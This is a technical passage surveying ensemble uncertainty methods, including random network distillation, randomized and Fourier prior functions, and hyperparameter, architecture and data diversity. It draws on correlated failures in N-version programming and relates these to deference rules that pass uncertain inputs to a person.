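Ciosek and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, prove that uncertainty estimates made from such copying errors are conservative, meaning that they never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian method. The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let the target g be a random draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Let h be the predictor trained on g's values at the training inputs. Given those values, let m(x) and v(x) be the mean and variance of g(x). Then

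$$E\big[(g(x)-h(x))^2\big]=v(x)+E\big[(m(x)-h(x))^2\big]\ \ge\ v(x).$$

The cross term disappears because h depends on g only through g's values at the training inputs. In a Gaussian process, v(x) depends on where the training inputs are and not on the values observed there, so it is also the posterior variance for the real task, even though the predictor has never used a real label.

The argument in this form has four conditions:

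- The target comes from the same Gaussian process that the hypothetical Bayesian method uses as its prior.
- The predictor learns about the target only from its values at the training inputs.
- The labels of the real task contain no noise, since noisy labels would leave more posterior uncertainty than exact copies of the target's values do.
- The expectation is an average over random targets, so the error of one target can be lower by chance.

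The argument holds even if the predictor is poorly trained. Poor training increases the second term and makes the uncertainty estimate more conservative, which avoids underestimates but may cause false alarms. Ciosek and colleagues also show that the estimates shrink to zero as data accumulate.

In the two-feature example, a linear predictor that starts from zero weights and copies a target of scale 1 has an expected squared error of 3.6 at (3, −1). This equals the posterior variance (a standard deviation of about 1.9). If the predictor starts from random weights of scale 1 instead, the expected squared error doubles to 7.2, because the parts of both networks that training leaves unchanged contribute to the error.

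### The 2026 equivalence results

The same factor of two appears in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, February 2026). The paper proves that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared copying error at an input equals the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble's predictions there. Its first statement of the result omits the one half, but the proof and a later theorem include it. The result requires all the networks to have the same architecture and the same distribution of random starting weights, and to train to convergence on squared error in infinitely small steps.

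Engineers usually give the target and the predictor several outputs and average the squared errors. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the average squared error over K outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance measured from an ensemble of K + 1 networks. This holds because the outputs are statistically independent at infinite width, even though they share all their hidden layers. With one output, the squared error has about a 25% chance of being less than a tenth of its expected value, which could make a novel input look familiar. Averaging over ten outputs reduces that chance to about 0.02%.

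The second main result replaces the random target with the function that He and colleagues add to their ensembles. The copying errors then have exactly the distribution of a Bayesian posterior around its mean, with no factor of one half. An engineer can draw a posterior sample by adding the copying error of one randomly chosen output to an estimate of the mean prediction.

Zanger and colleagues checked both results with two-layer networks trained on ten inputs. They compared 512 separate models with one distilled network that had 512 outputs, and the gap between the two variance estimates shrank sharply as the layers became wider. How the two methods relate at ordinary widths is an open question, because such networks, unlike infinitely wide ones, learn new features during training.

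The equivalence affects premise 3 because neither network in distillation receives a label from the real task, yet the copying error gives the ensemble's variance at every input. In this limit, training an ensemble on systematically wrong labels instead of correct ones therefore doesn't change how much its members disagree at any input. Their disagreement measures how far an input is from the training inputs, using a distance determined by the architecture, and contains no information about whether the answer is right.

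### How training can cancel the prior beyond the data

Training cancels each member's prior at the training inputs, and the cancellation can extend further. In a wide network, what remains of the prior on a new input is

$$p(x)-\sum_i q_i(x)\,p(x_i).$$

The sum is the trainable network's estimate of p(x), based on the prior's values at the training inputs. Where that estimate is accurate, the prior has no effect and the members agree.

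In the two-feature example, this happens at the input (30, 10), which is ten times larger than any training input but points in the same direction. Every member predicts exactly 10, whatever its prior. This is correct if the true label is the second feature itself. But the sign of the second feature fits the training data equally well, and if that is the true label, the correct answer is 1 and every member is wrong by 9 even though their predictions are identical.

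A curved prior may still affect predictions outside the training data, but only where the trainable network's extrapolation does not cancel it. Suppose that all training labels are zero for inputs between −1 and 1, and that one member's prior equals x up to x = 2 and stays at 2 beyond that. The trainable network learns −x on the training range. If it continues in a straight line, the sum is still zero at x = 1.9, where there are no data. The sum becomes nonzero only beyond x = 2, and reaches −3 at x = 5. Members whose priors stay straight out to x = 5 would all predict zero up to that point.

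Burda and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful training algorithm might defeat their method by finding a predictor that copies the target on every possible input, which would leave no error anywhere. Their digit test suggests that ordinary gradient descent does not do this. Under the assumptions of the conservatism theorem, it also cannot happen on average unless the target's values at the training inputs determine its values elsewhere. If every possible target were a straight line, for example, two training points would fix the whole line and the posterior variance would be zero. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how varied the functions in the prior are. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls the choice of prior critical, though most work uses ordinary random networks.

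### Spread without a correct answer

When training responds linearly to the labels, as in the linear model and very wide networks, a member's prediction splits into two parts:

$$g_k(x)=\underbrace{h_y(x)}_{\text{fit to the labels}}+\underbrace{p_k(x)-h_{p_k}(x)}_{\text{what remains of the prior}}.$$

Here $h_y$ is what the trainable network would learn from the labels alone, and $h_{p_k}$ is what it would learn if the labels were the prior's values. The $h_y$ term is the same for every member, apart from any noise added to the labels and differences in starting weights. The $h_{p_k}$ term averages to zero across members when the priors do, so adding members moves the ensemble's average towards $h_y$. In the two-feature example, $h_y$ is 0.8 but the right answer is −1, and the prior functions reveal uncertainty about that answer without correcting it.

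A posterior distribution guarantees that, if the true function is drawn from the prior, it lies within two standard deviations of the posterior mean about 95% of the time. In the two-feature example, the true weights are (0, 1), a typical draw from a prior of scale 1, and the right answer is only 0.95 standard deviations below the mean. About 13% of five-member ensembles still have no member with the right sign. The guarantee does not apply to a particular true function that the prior makes very unlikely.

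Such a truth arises when the correct cue is weak. If the training inputs become (3s, 0.1s) and the label still follows the second feature, which is thirty times smaller than the first, the true weights are (0, 10), ten standard deviations from the prior's centre. For the conflicting input (3, −0.1), a prior of scale 1 gives predictions with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, so only about one member in three million predicts the right sign. This resembles the case of an easy shortcut and a harder true rule, where premise 3 was already weakest.

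Osband and colleagues note that a random prior is exponentially unlikely to encode a good strategy for an agent, so they do not expect the priors to supply the correct answer. Exploration requires only that some member predicts enough reward in a new situation for the agent to go there. The real outcome then corrects the prediction. A deference rule can use disagreement in the same way, since the person who takes over supplies the answer. But the rule triggers only if the disagreement exceeds its threshold, and with the faint cue the standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 1.9.

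## How well fixed random priors work in practice

The guarantees for randomized prior functions cover linear models and infinitely wide networks, so only experiments can show how these priors affect ordinary networks. Adding them to an ensemble has usually made the disagreement among its members a more realistic measure of uncertainty, and a well-chosen prior also makes that disagreement more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, the benefit depends heavily on which random functions serve as priors, and ensembles that got better at detecting unfamiliar inputs have not always got better at detecting errors.

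### Exploration with and without priors

Osband and colleagues first tested their priors on agents searching for a rare reward. In one task, the agent drops through an N × N grid one row at a time, moving left or right at each step. Moves to the right carry a small penalty, and only an agent that moves right every time reaches the reward. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn to do this.

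One experiment compared three ensembles of 20 small networks, all trained on bootstrapped data. One had no prior, one had a penalty that pulled each member's weights towards their random starting values, and one had added prior functions. Only the ensemble with prior functions solved large $N \times N$ grids, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. The penalty had little effect. In a linear model the penalty and the prior function are equivalent, so the result shows how far deep networks can depart from the linear theory.

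In a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it, only the ensemble with priors earned any positive reward. Success at exploration is an indirect test of uncertainty, though, because an agent can benefit from disagreement that is much too large.

### Predictions for several inputs at once

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measured the quality of uncertainty more directly. It used random networks to generate classification problems with two labels, so the true probabilities are known. It scored predictions by their loss, where lower is better, both for one input at a time and for ten inputs together. As in the tests of resampling, the joint loss measures how realistic the disagreement is.

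| Method | Accuracy | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with priors | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling, a much slower Bayesian method | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The ensemble with priors had almost the same loss on single inputs as the ordinary ensemble, but its joint loss was 25% lower. This advantage was largest when training data were scarce. The priors therefore changed how much of the uncertainty appeared as disagreement but hardly improved the averaged prediction. A deference rule based on disagreement could benefit from this change, while one based on total uncertainty would gain little.

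The ensemble with priors could also use bootstrapping, which might account for part of the difference. Dwaracherla and colleagues separated the effects of priors and bootstrapping on testbed problems with 100 input features. Priors alone clearly improved joint predictions, and bootstrapping added nothing when they tuned the settings for each problem. But the test favoured priors, because they had the same architecture as the networks that generated the problems.

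Dwaracherla and colleagues then used small random convolutional networks as priors on CIFAR-10, with training sets of 10 to 50,000 images. Priors again improved joint predictions but not single ones, and they helped more in ensembles of 100 members than in ensembles of 10. On the partly relabelled version of CIFAR-10, where resampling had helped, priors made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that random convolutional networks were ineffective priors there.

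Later work extended the idea to single networks that take a random index as an extra input, so that each index value acts as an ensemble member with its own prior. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) found that better joint predictions were associated with better decisions in tasks where an agent learns by trying actions. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), who study how to choose which examples to label in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, caution that uncertainty estimates are often hard to keep accurate as more data arrive.

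The testbed and CIFAR-10 comparisons show that priors improve disagreement when data are limited. They do not test premise 2 under distribution shift, because their test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs.

### Why the choice of random function matters

A fixed random prior keeps the members' predictions different only where training fails to cancel it. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zürich, found that training too easily cancels the usual prior, a randomly initialized network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

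In one experiment, the training inputs lay in three tight clusters on a line from 0 to 10. A bootstrapped ensemble and an ensemble with random ReLU priors both became confident in the gaps between clusters, even where their predictions were inaccurate. The ReLU priors were nearly straight lines over this range, so a trainable network that cancels its prior at the clusters tends to cancel it in the gaps too.

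The proposed replacement is a random Fourier prior, a sum of m randomly chosen waves:

$$p(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

The shifts $b_i$ are random, and the frequencies $\omega_i$ come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The number ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far an input has to move before the prior's value changes substantially. For two inputs a distance d apart, the prior's values have a correlation of

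$$e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}.$$

Suppose the only training inputs are 0 and 2, and the prior's values have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much spread remains at two new inputs if training cancels the prior as fully as its values at 0 and 2 allow.

| Prior | Spread at 1, the middle of the gap | Spread at 0.1, beside a training input |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 |
| Fourier, ℓ = 2 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
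| Fourier, ℓ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Fourier, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Fourier, ℓ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With a long length scale, members nearly agree in the gap. With a very short one, they disagree almost as much beside a training input as in the gap, which would cause false alarms. The useful values lie in between and depend on how quickly the true function varies.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and ranking errors

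The Zürich researchers also tested the priors on eight tabular datasets, such as measurements of concrete strength. They sorted each dataset by one input column, held out the middle third as unfamiliar data and trained on most of the rest. The AUROC in the table measures how well disagreement separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones with unusually large errors. The last column gives the correlation between disagreement and error size across familiar and unfamiliar inputs together.

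| Ensemble | Mean AUROC | Mean correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU network prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

Fourier priors detected unfamiliar inputs best on average, but not on every dataset. For building energy use, the bootstrapped ensemble had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.856 for the best Fourier prior. The AUROC leaves out unfamiliar inputs that the model predicted well, so false alarms on them do not lower the score.

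The bootstrapped ensemble best predicted the size of errors, probably because its members learned from the labels and the networks that cancel the priors did not. As in random network distillation, what remains of a prior therefore depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on which of them have noisy labels or follow a pattern that is hard to learn. This weakens the case for using such priors in a deference rule, which has to catch errors, not just unfamiliar inputs.

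Fourier priors did track errors better than the bootstrapped ensemble on an artificial task whose true function came from a matching random process (0.681 against 0.410 at ℓ = 0.5), so the match between prior and task seems to matter a great deal. In the study's exploration tasks, the best of four length scales was 1 in a two-dimensional maze and 7.5 for a simulated running cheetah. The researchers chose these values by comparing how well the agents explored. An engineer setting up a deference rule cannot make that comparison for unfamiliar inputs that have not yet occurred.

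### How large the prior should be

The prior's scale β matters in practice because random seeds also cause disagreement and because training never cancels the prior perfectly. If the prior were the only source of disagreement and training responded linearly, doubling β would double disagreement everywhere, so doubling the threshold as well would leave every decision unchanged.

Suppose that seeds alone give members a spread of 0.1 on every input and that, after training, the prior contributes a spread of 0.05β on familiar inputs and 0.3β on unfamiliar ones. The two sources are independent, so their variances add.

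| β | Spread on familiar inputs | Spread on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 3.00 |

A threshold of 0.2 works at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the prior changes almost nothing, and at β = 10 the same threshold also sends familiar inputs to a person. Raising the threshold at β = 10 would fix the false alarms but would not make the predictions more accurate, because the prior typically puts each member off by 0.5 on familiar inputs, and averaging five members reduces this only to about 0.22.

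Osband and colleagues saw both problems in the pole-balancing task. With a small β, the agent soon settled on standing still, which brings no penalty or reward. With a large β, it took longer to overcome the prior's effect.

### Noise in value targets

Priors cause a further problem in agents that learn values, which are estimates of the total future reward from a state. Training moves the value of the current state s towards $r+\gamma Q(s')$, where r is the reward just received, Q(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If a member's value is the sum of a trainable network f and a prior p, then f learns as if the reward had been

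$$r+\gamma p(s')-p(s).$$

Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a member's prior is 0.2 at the current state and 1.0 at the next. The trainable network learns from an apparent reward of 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfectly trained network would cancel these false rewards exactly. In practice, according to the Zürich researchers, the false rewards act as noise that spreads from one state's value to the next during training.

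Their remedy divides the work among three networks. The first learns values from real rewards alone. The second learns to cancel the prior at states in the training data, so whatever remains of the prior indicates novelty. The third learns how much of this remainder the agent can expect to meet later, so a familiar state counts as uncertain if it leads to unfamiliar ones.

To test the remedy, the researchers fixed an agent's behaviour and trained only its value estimates. On the pole-balancing task, separate training improved both the detection of rarely visited states and the correlation between uncertainty and error. On the cheetah task, it improved both measures only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Even with separate training, value estimates remained poor in some rarely visited states.

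### Priors designed to differ

Independent random draws can produce two similar priors by chance. Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the priors to differ before the agent collects any data, and then freeze them. Their training loss has three parts:

- a reward, up to a limit, for moving a member's preferences among actions away from the ensemble's median
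- a reward for curvature, estimated from how the output bends between nearby states
- a penalty on large outputs, which could make later training unstable.

In a one-dimensional example, ordinary random priors again produced nearly straight lines. Training for disagreement alone pushed the lines apart but left them almost straight, and only the curvature term made them bend.

Weng and Li tested the priors on a task where the agent must guess a sequence of N binary actions and is rewarded only if all of them are right. Within 5,000 episodes, the ensemble with designed priors solved the task at N = 17, which has 131,072 possible sequences. Acting at random solved it only up to N = 11. Ensembles with random priors did about as well as those with none, unlike in the earlier grid results. Scale may explain the difference, since Osband and colleagues multiplied their priors by 10 on the grid, while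 Weng and Li added theirs unscaled.

Designed priors sped up learning on three standard control tasks, but on two of them all three kinds of ensemble eventually reached similar rewards. Weng and Li measured rewards and exploration but did not measure whether disagreement among ensemble members matched the agent's errors. Their method needs sample states from across the whole range of possible inputs, which are easy to generate for a cart and pole but much harder for photographs.

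### When distance is a poor guide

A Fourier prior treats inputs as similar when their raw values are close, which can be misleading for images. In a 10 × 10 black image with a white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one pixel sideways changes 20 pixels, so the new image is √20, or about 4.5, from the original. Changing one corner pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of only 1. If the original is the only training image and ℓ is 4, the remaining spread is 0.84 for the shifted line and 0.25 for the changed pixel.

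Shifting the line is harmless if the task is to recognize it, but the corner pixel could be a misleading shortcut. The spread grows with distance at every length scale, so it is always larger for the shift than for the change to the corner pixel. Such a prior can therefore cause a false alarm about a harmless change and fail to flag a small one that makes every member wrong.

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) made a similar objection to novelty detectors, which typically react to any unfamiliar image, even when the difference doesn't matter to the task. Osband and colleagues raised it against methods that reward agents for visiting rarely seen states, since the right action can be obvious in a state that looks new and unclear in one that looks familiar. They argue that their own method avoids the problem because its trainable networks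 learn features relevant to the task. That defence is weaker for the Zürich design, where the networks that cancel the priors never receive labels. The Zürich researchers tested only numerical measurements, not images, and acknowledge that their simple smoothness assumptions may become limiting with more complex inputs.

A prior could instead operate on features from a pretrained network, which may capture similarity better than raw pixels do. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) suggests a related approach, pretraining the prior's own parameters to give it a meaningful distribution over functions. But if two inputs have the same pretrained features, every prior that uses only those features gives the same output for both. Such priors cannot make members disagree about one input while they agree about the other, even if the correct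 answers differ.

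## Varying architectures, hyperparameters and training data

Random priors make members differ where there are no data, but they don't change what members learn from the labels. An engineer can change that by giving members different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), architectures, training objectives or training data.

Image models' errors overlap least when the models differ in both training objective and data source. Changing the architecture reduces the overlap less, and changing the hyperparameters reduces it only slightly more than changing the random seed. In the main study of this question, even the most different pair of similarly accurate models failed together about twice as often as independent models would.

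### How two methods can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's argument assumes that all members come from one population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to forced diversity, in which a designer requires different versions of a program to be developed by different methods. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the probabilities that members trained by methods A and B fail on input x. The probability that one member of each kind fails on the same input is

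$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

When both members come from a single method, the covariance is the variance of θ, which is never negative. The covariance can be negative when the members come from two methods, A and B, and the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The members then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

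Suppose each method produces members that, as in the earlier example, fail with probability 0.9 on a hard 10% of inputs and 0.02 on the rest. If their errors were independent, two members from different methods would both be wrong on 1.2% of inputs, but the actual figure depends on how many hard inputs the methods share.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both members wrong | Ratio to independence |
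|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1% | 7.0 |
| Half | 4.3% | 3.7 |
| None | 0.4% | 0.3 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this kind of ratio for pairs of AI systems in which one writes software and the other checks it.

The shared hard inputs also limit larger ensembles. Four members trained by method A are all wrong on 6.6% of inputs. If two members are trained by each method instead, all four are wrong on 3.3% of inputs when the methods share half their hard inputs, and on less than 0.01% when they share none.

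Littlewood and Miller showed that diverse decisions during development make diverse behaviour likely. They also found the best way to divide the methods among versions for certain systems that need only one working version, but found no simple equivalent for majority votes among three versions. A deference rule that reacts to any dissent resembles the first kind of system, because one correct member is enough to break a wrong consensus. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the formula, like Eckhardt and Lee's result, describes only averages. An engineer therefore still has to measure the particular models in an ensemble.

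### Independently written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

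Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight failed at once. With independent failures at such low rates, the chance of eight programs failing together on even one of a million inputs would be less than one in a billion. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

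Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The result shows that separate teams are not enough to prevent correlated failures, but it does not contradict Littlewood and Miller, because all the students used Pascal and nobody required them to use different methods. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

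*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the 2026 repetition, comes closer to forced diversity by using 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 21 failed at least once. Among these 21, 65% of pairs written by the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs written by different systems and 55% of pairs in different programming languages.

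Many of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. A program with this mistake wrongly outputs that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3, whatever language it is written in.

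Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude similarly from the older evidence that diversity improves reliability somewhat, but that nobody can assume failures are independent.

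### Varying the hyperparameters

For neural networks, hyperparameters are the easiest part of the method to vary. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced hyper-deep ensembles, which combine different hyperparameters with different random starts. An ensemble of K members takes four steps:

1. Train many networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, such as the strength of weight decay.
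2. Choose K of them by greedy selection, which adds one network at a time. Each addition is the network that gives the ensemble the lowest loss on held-out validation data. The same network can be chosen more than once, which gives it more weight.
3. Train a network from each of K random starts for every distinct setting chosen in step 2.
4. Apply greedy selection again to these networks to choose the final K members.

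Greedy selection can choose a weaker network that makes different mistakes. Suppose three networks assign the following probabilities to the correct labels of two validation images. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.

| Ensemble | First image | Second image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
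| A and C | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The procedure first picks A, which has the lowest loss. Although C is the worst of the three by itself, the procedure adds it next because it does well on the image where A does poorly. Adding B would make the ensemble worse than A alone.

Wenzel and colleagues compared ensembles of four ResNet-20 networks with different hyperparameters, chosen from a search, against ordinary deep ensembles that used the best single setting from the same search. Varying the hyperparameters raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.7% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10. Disagreement divided by error rate also rose, from 1.18 to 1.32 on CIFAR-100. When the search covers 100 settings, the method takes up to 116 training runs, compared with about 104 for the tuned deep ensemble, so it requires little extra training for an engineer who would tune the settings anyway.

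However, all the ensemble methods had similar average accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 images, so these experiments give little reason to expect hyperparameter diversity to protect against distribution shift.

### Searching for architectures that complement each other

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to architectures in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*. Neural ensemble search trains a pool of networks with different operations and connections between layers, then chooses the members by greedy selection, this time using each network at most once.

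The simpler version draws the architectures at random, while the other evolves them from a population of trained networks. At each step, the evolutionary version uses greedy selection to find a group of networks that performs well as an ensemble, then picks a random member of that group as a parent. It makes a small random change to the parent's architecture, trains the new network and adds it to the population in place of the oldest one. When the training budget runs out, greedy selection chooses the final ensemble from all the networks trained during the search.

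The table compares evolved ensembles of ten networks with the best of three ensembles that each repeat a single architecture. The figures are error rates, and the last two columns are for the most severe distortions.

| Dataset | One architecture, original images | Mixed, original images | One architecture, distorted images | Mixed, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
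| CIFAR-100 | 30.9% | 30.4% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% | 70.2% |

The gains are half a point or less on original images and larger on distorted CIFAR images. For the distorted images, Zaidi and colleagues chose the ensemble members using validation images with other kinds of distortion. They chose the architecture of the best single-architecture ensemble the same way, so the comparison is fair, but an engineer without shifted validation data may not get the same benefit.

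Part of the improvement could come from choosing the best members out of hundreds of networks, so Zaidi and colleagues also applied greedy selection to hundreds of copies of one architecture trained from different random starts. On Tiny ImageNet, with 400 training runs for each method, both versions of neural ensemble search did better, and the evolved version did better even with 200 runs.

Different architectures do not guarantee more disagreement. On CIFAR-100, disagreement divided by the average error rate was 0.943 for the evolved ensemble and 0.946 for one single-architecture ensemble whose members were less accurate. Networks that differed by one random architectural change also made similar predictions.

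A very good architecture can also matter more than diversity. In another test, Zaidi and colleagues had access to every trained network in a set of 15,625 architectures, so they could build an ensemble of three copies of the best one. On CIFAR-10 its error rate was 7.2%, compared with 7.6% for the evolved ensemble. On CIFAR-100 the evolved ensemble had the lower error rate, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%.

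### From a new seed to a new dataset

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared all these sources of variation by collecting 82 image models and pairing each with a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ordered the pairs by how much the training methods differed, starting with differences in only the random seed, then in hyperparameters, architecture, training objective and finally training data. Their main comparison used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not explain the results.

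The table gives one or two examples from each step. SimCLR first learns, without labels, to match altered copies of the same image. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images from the web with their captions. The study reports the split rate, the share of images that exactly one model gets right. The split rate and the two models' accuracies determine the joint error rate and φ, taking 76.5% as the standard network's accuracy.

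| Second model | Main difference | Split rate | Both wrong | φ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random seed | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Learning rate and weight decay | 10.1% | 18.8% | 0.72 | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.6% | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Larger labelled dataset | 12.5% | 16.6% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
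| CLIP-S | Objective and web data | 16.9% | 15.5% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and web data | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

Errors overlapped less at almost every step, and the largest changes came with both web data and a new objective. The larger labelled dataset reduced φ no more than SimCLR's new objective did, so more data of a similar kind may not be enough. The steps don't isolate single causes, because a model with a new objective or dataset often also has a new architecture and hyperparameters.

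The effective-size formula gives about 1.1 independent models for the first pair and about 1.5 for the last. If the models in the last pair failed independently, they would both be wrong on 5.8% of images instead of 12.5%. The study doesn't report how often they gave the same wrong label, so the table cannot show how many of these joint errors a deference rule would miss.

"Zero-shot" means that ALIGN classified the images by comparing them with the class names, without training on ImageNet labels. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested ALIGN with a final classifier trained on those labels, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 84.7%, and its φ with the standard ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to about 0.48. For a larger version of CLIP, φ rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Training on the same labels as the ResNet-50 made these models more accurate but also made their errors more similar to the ResNet-50's.

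The two-feature example shows why the source of the data can matter more than the architecture. Members trained from zero weights on inputs (3s, s) all predict the wrong sign for the input (3, −1). A member trained on a source where the first feature is always zero, with inputs (0, s), would learn the weights (0, 1) and predict −1. Its disagreement with the other members would expose their error. By contrast, the four architectures that Shah and colleagues trained on the same images of digits and vehicles all relied on the digit.

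If the engineer had both datasets, training every member on all the data would be even better, because only the weights (0, 1) fit both. Separate training is most useful when the data cannot be combined, such as when one member is a pretrained model whose developers have not released its training data.

### Why a less accurate model can help

When two models disagree, their averaged prediction usually follows the more confident one. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that an ensemble resolved more of these disagreements correctly when its models' training methods differed more. In their figures, two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in seed resolved roughly 60% of disagreements correctly, compared with roughly 80% for a ResNet-50 paired with zero-shot ALIGN.

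The reason seems to be specialization. CLIP-S did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on natural ones, and each tended to be more confident on images that only it got right. Every model was first adjusted by temperature scaling so that their confidences could be compared fairly when their predictions conflicted.

This is how a weaker model can improve a stronger one. A zero-shot version of CLIP-S was only 63.3% accurate, but averaging its predictions with those of ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. CLIP-S was right and ResNet-50 wrong on about 7% of images, while the reverse was true on about 20%. Accuracy rose because the ensemble resolved enough of these conflicts in favour of the correct model. In a larger test, combining a model of 82.9% accuracy with models of at most 77.4% produced an ensemble of 86.7% accuracy.

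Adding a weaker model can also reduce accuracy. The same study combined ResNet-50 with a model called MPL, which was 90.2% accurate on its own, and accuracy fell to 89.0%. Two other models with about 88% to 89% accuracy also did worse when combined with ResNet-50. When predictions are averaged with equal weight, the weaker model's errors can outweigh the stronger model's correct predictions too often.

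Forced diversity doesn't guarantee fewer joint errors either. In the example with hard and easy inputs, two members trained by method A are both wrong on 8.1% of inputs. Suppose method B produces members that fail with probability 0.95 on the same hard inputs and 0.2 on the others. One member from each method are then both wrong on

$$0.1(0.9)(0.95)+0.9(0.02)(0.2)\approx 8.9\%$$

of inputs. Replacing an A member with a B member would increase the number of splits, because B makes many mistakes of its own, but it would also increase the number of joint errors.

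### Mixed ensembles and distribution shift

Zaidi and colleagues' gains on distorted images suggest that mixing architectures might make an ensemble more robust. But Abe and colleagues found that mixed ensembles were no more accurate on shifted data than single networks that matched them on familiar data. They sorted their models by accuracy into groups and built each ensemble from four models drawn at random from the same group, so its members could differ in architecture and training method but had similar accuracy.

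The two studies are compatible. Abe and colleagues chose members at random, while Zaidi and colleagues chose them for how well they performed together on distorted validation images. The gains Zaidi and colleagues found may therefore depend on validation data that resemble the shifted data the ensemble will face. Their study also did not compare ensembles with equal accuracy on familiar data.

Neither result settles whether mixed ensembles make better deference rules. Two ensembles with the same accuracy on shifted images can differ in how often their members agree on a wrong label, and Abe and colleagues did not measure that rate for their mixed ensembles.

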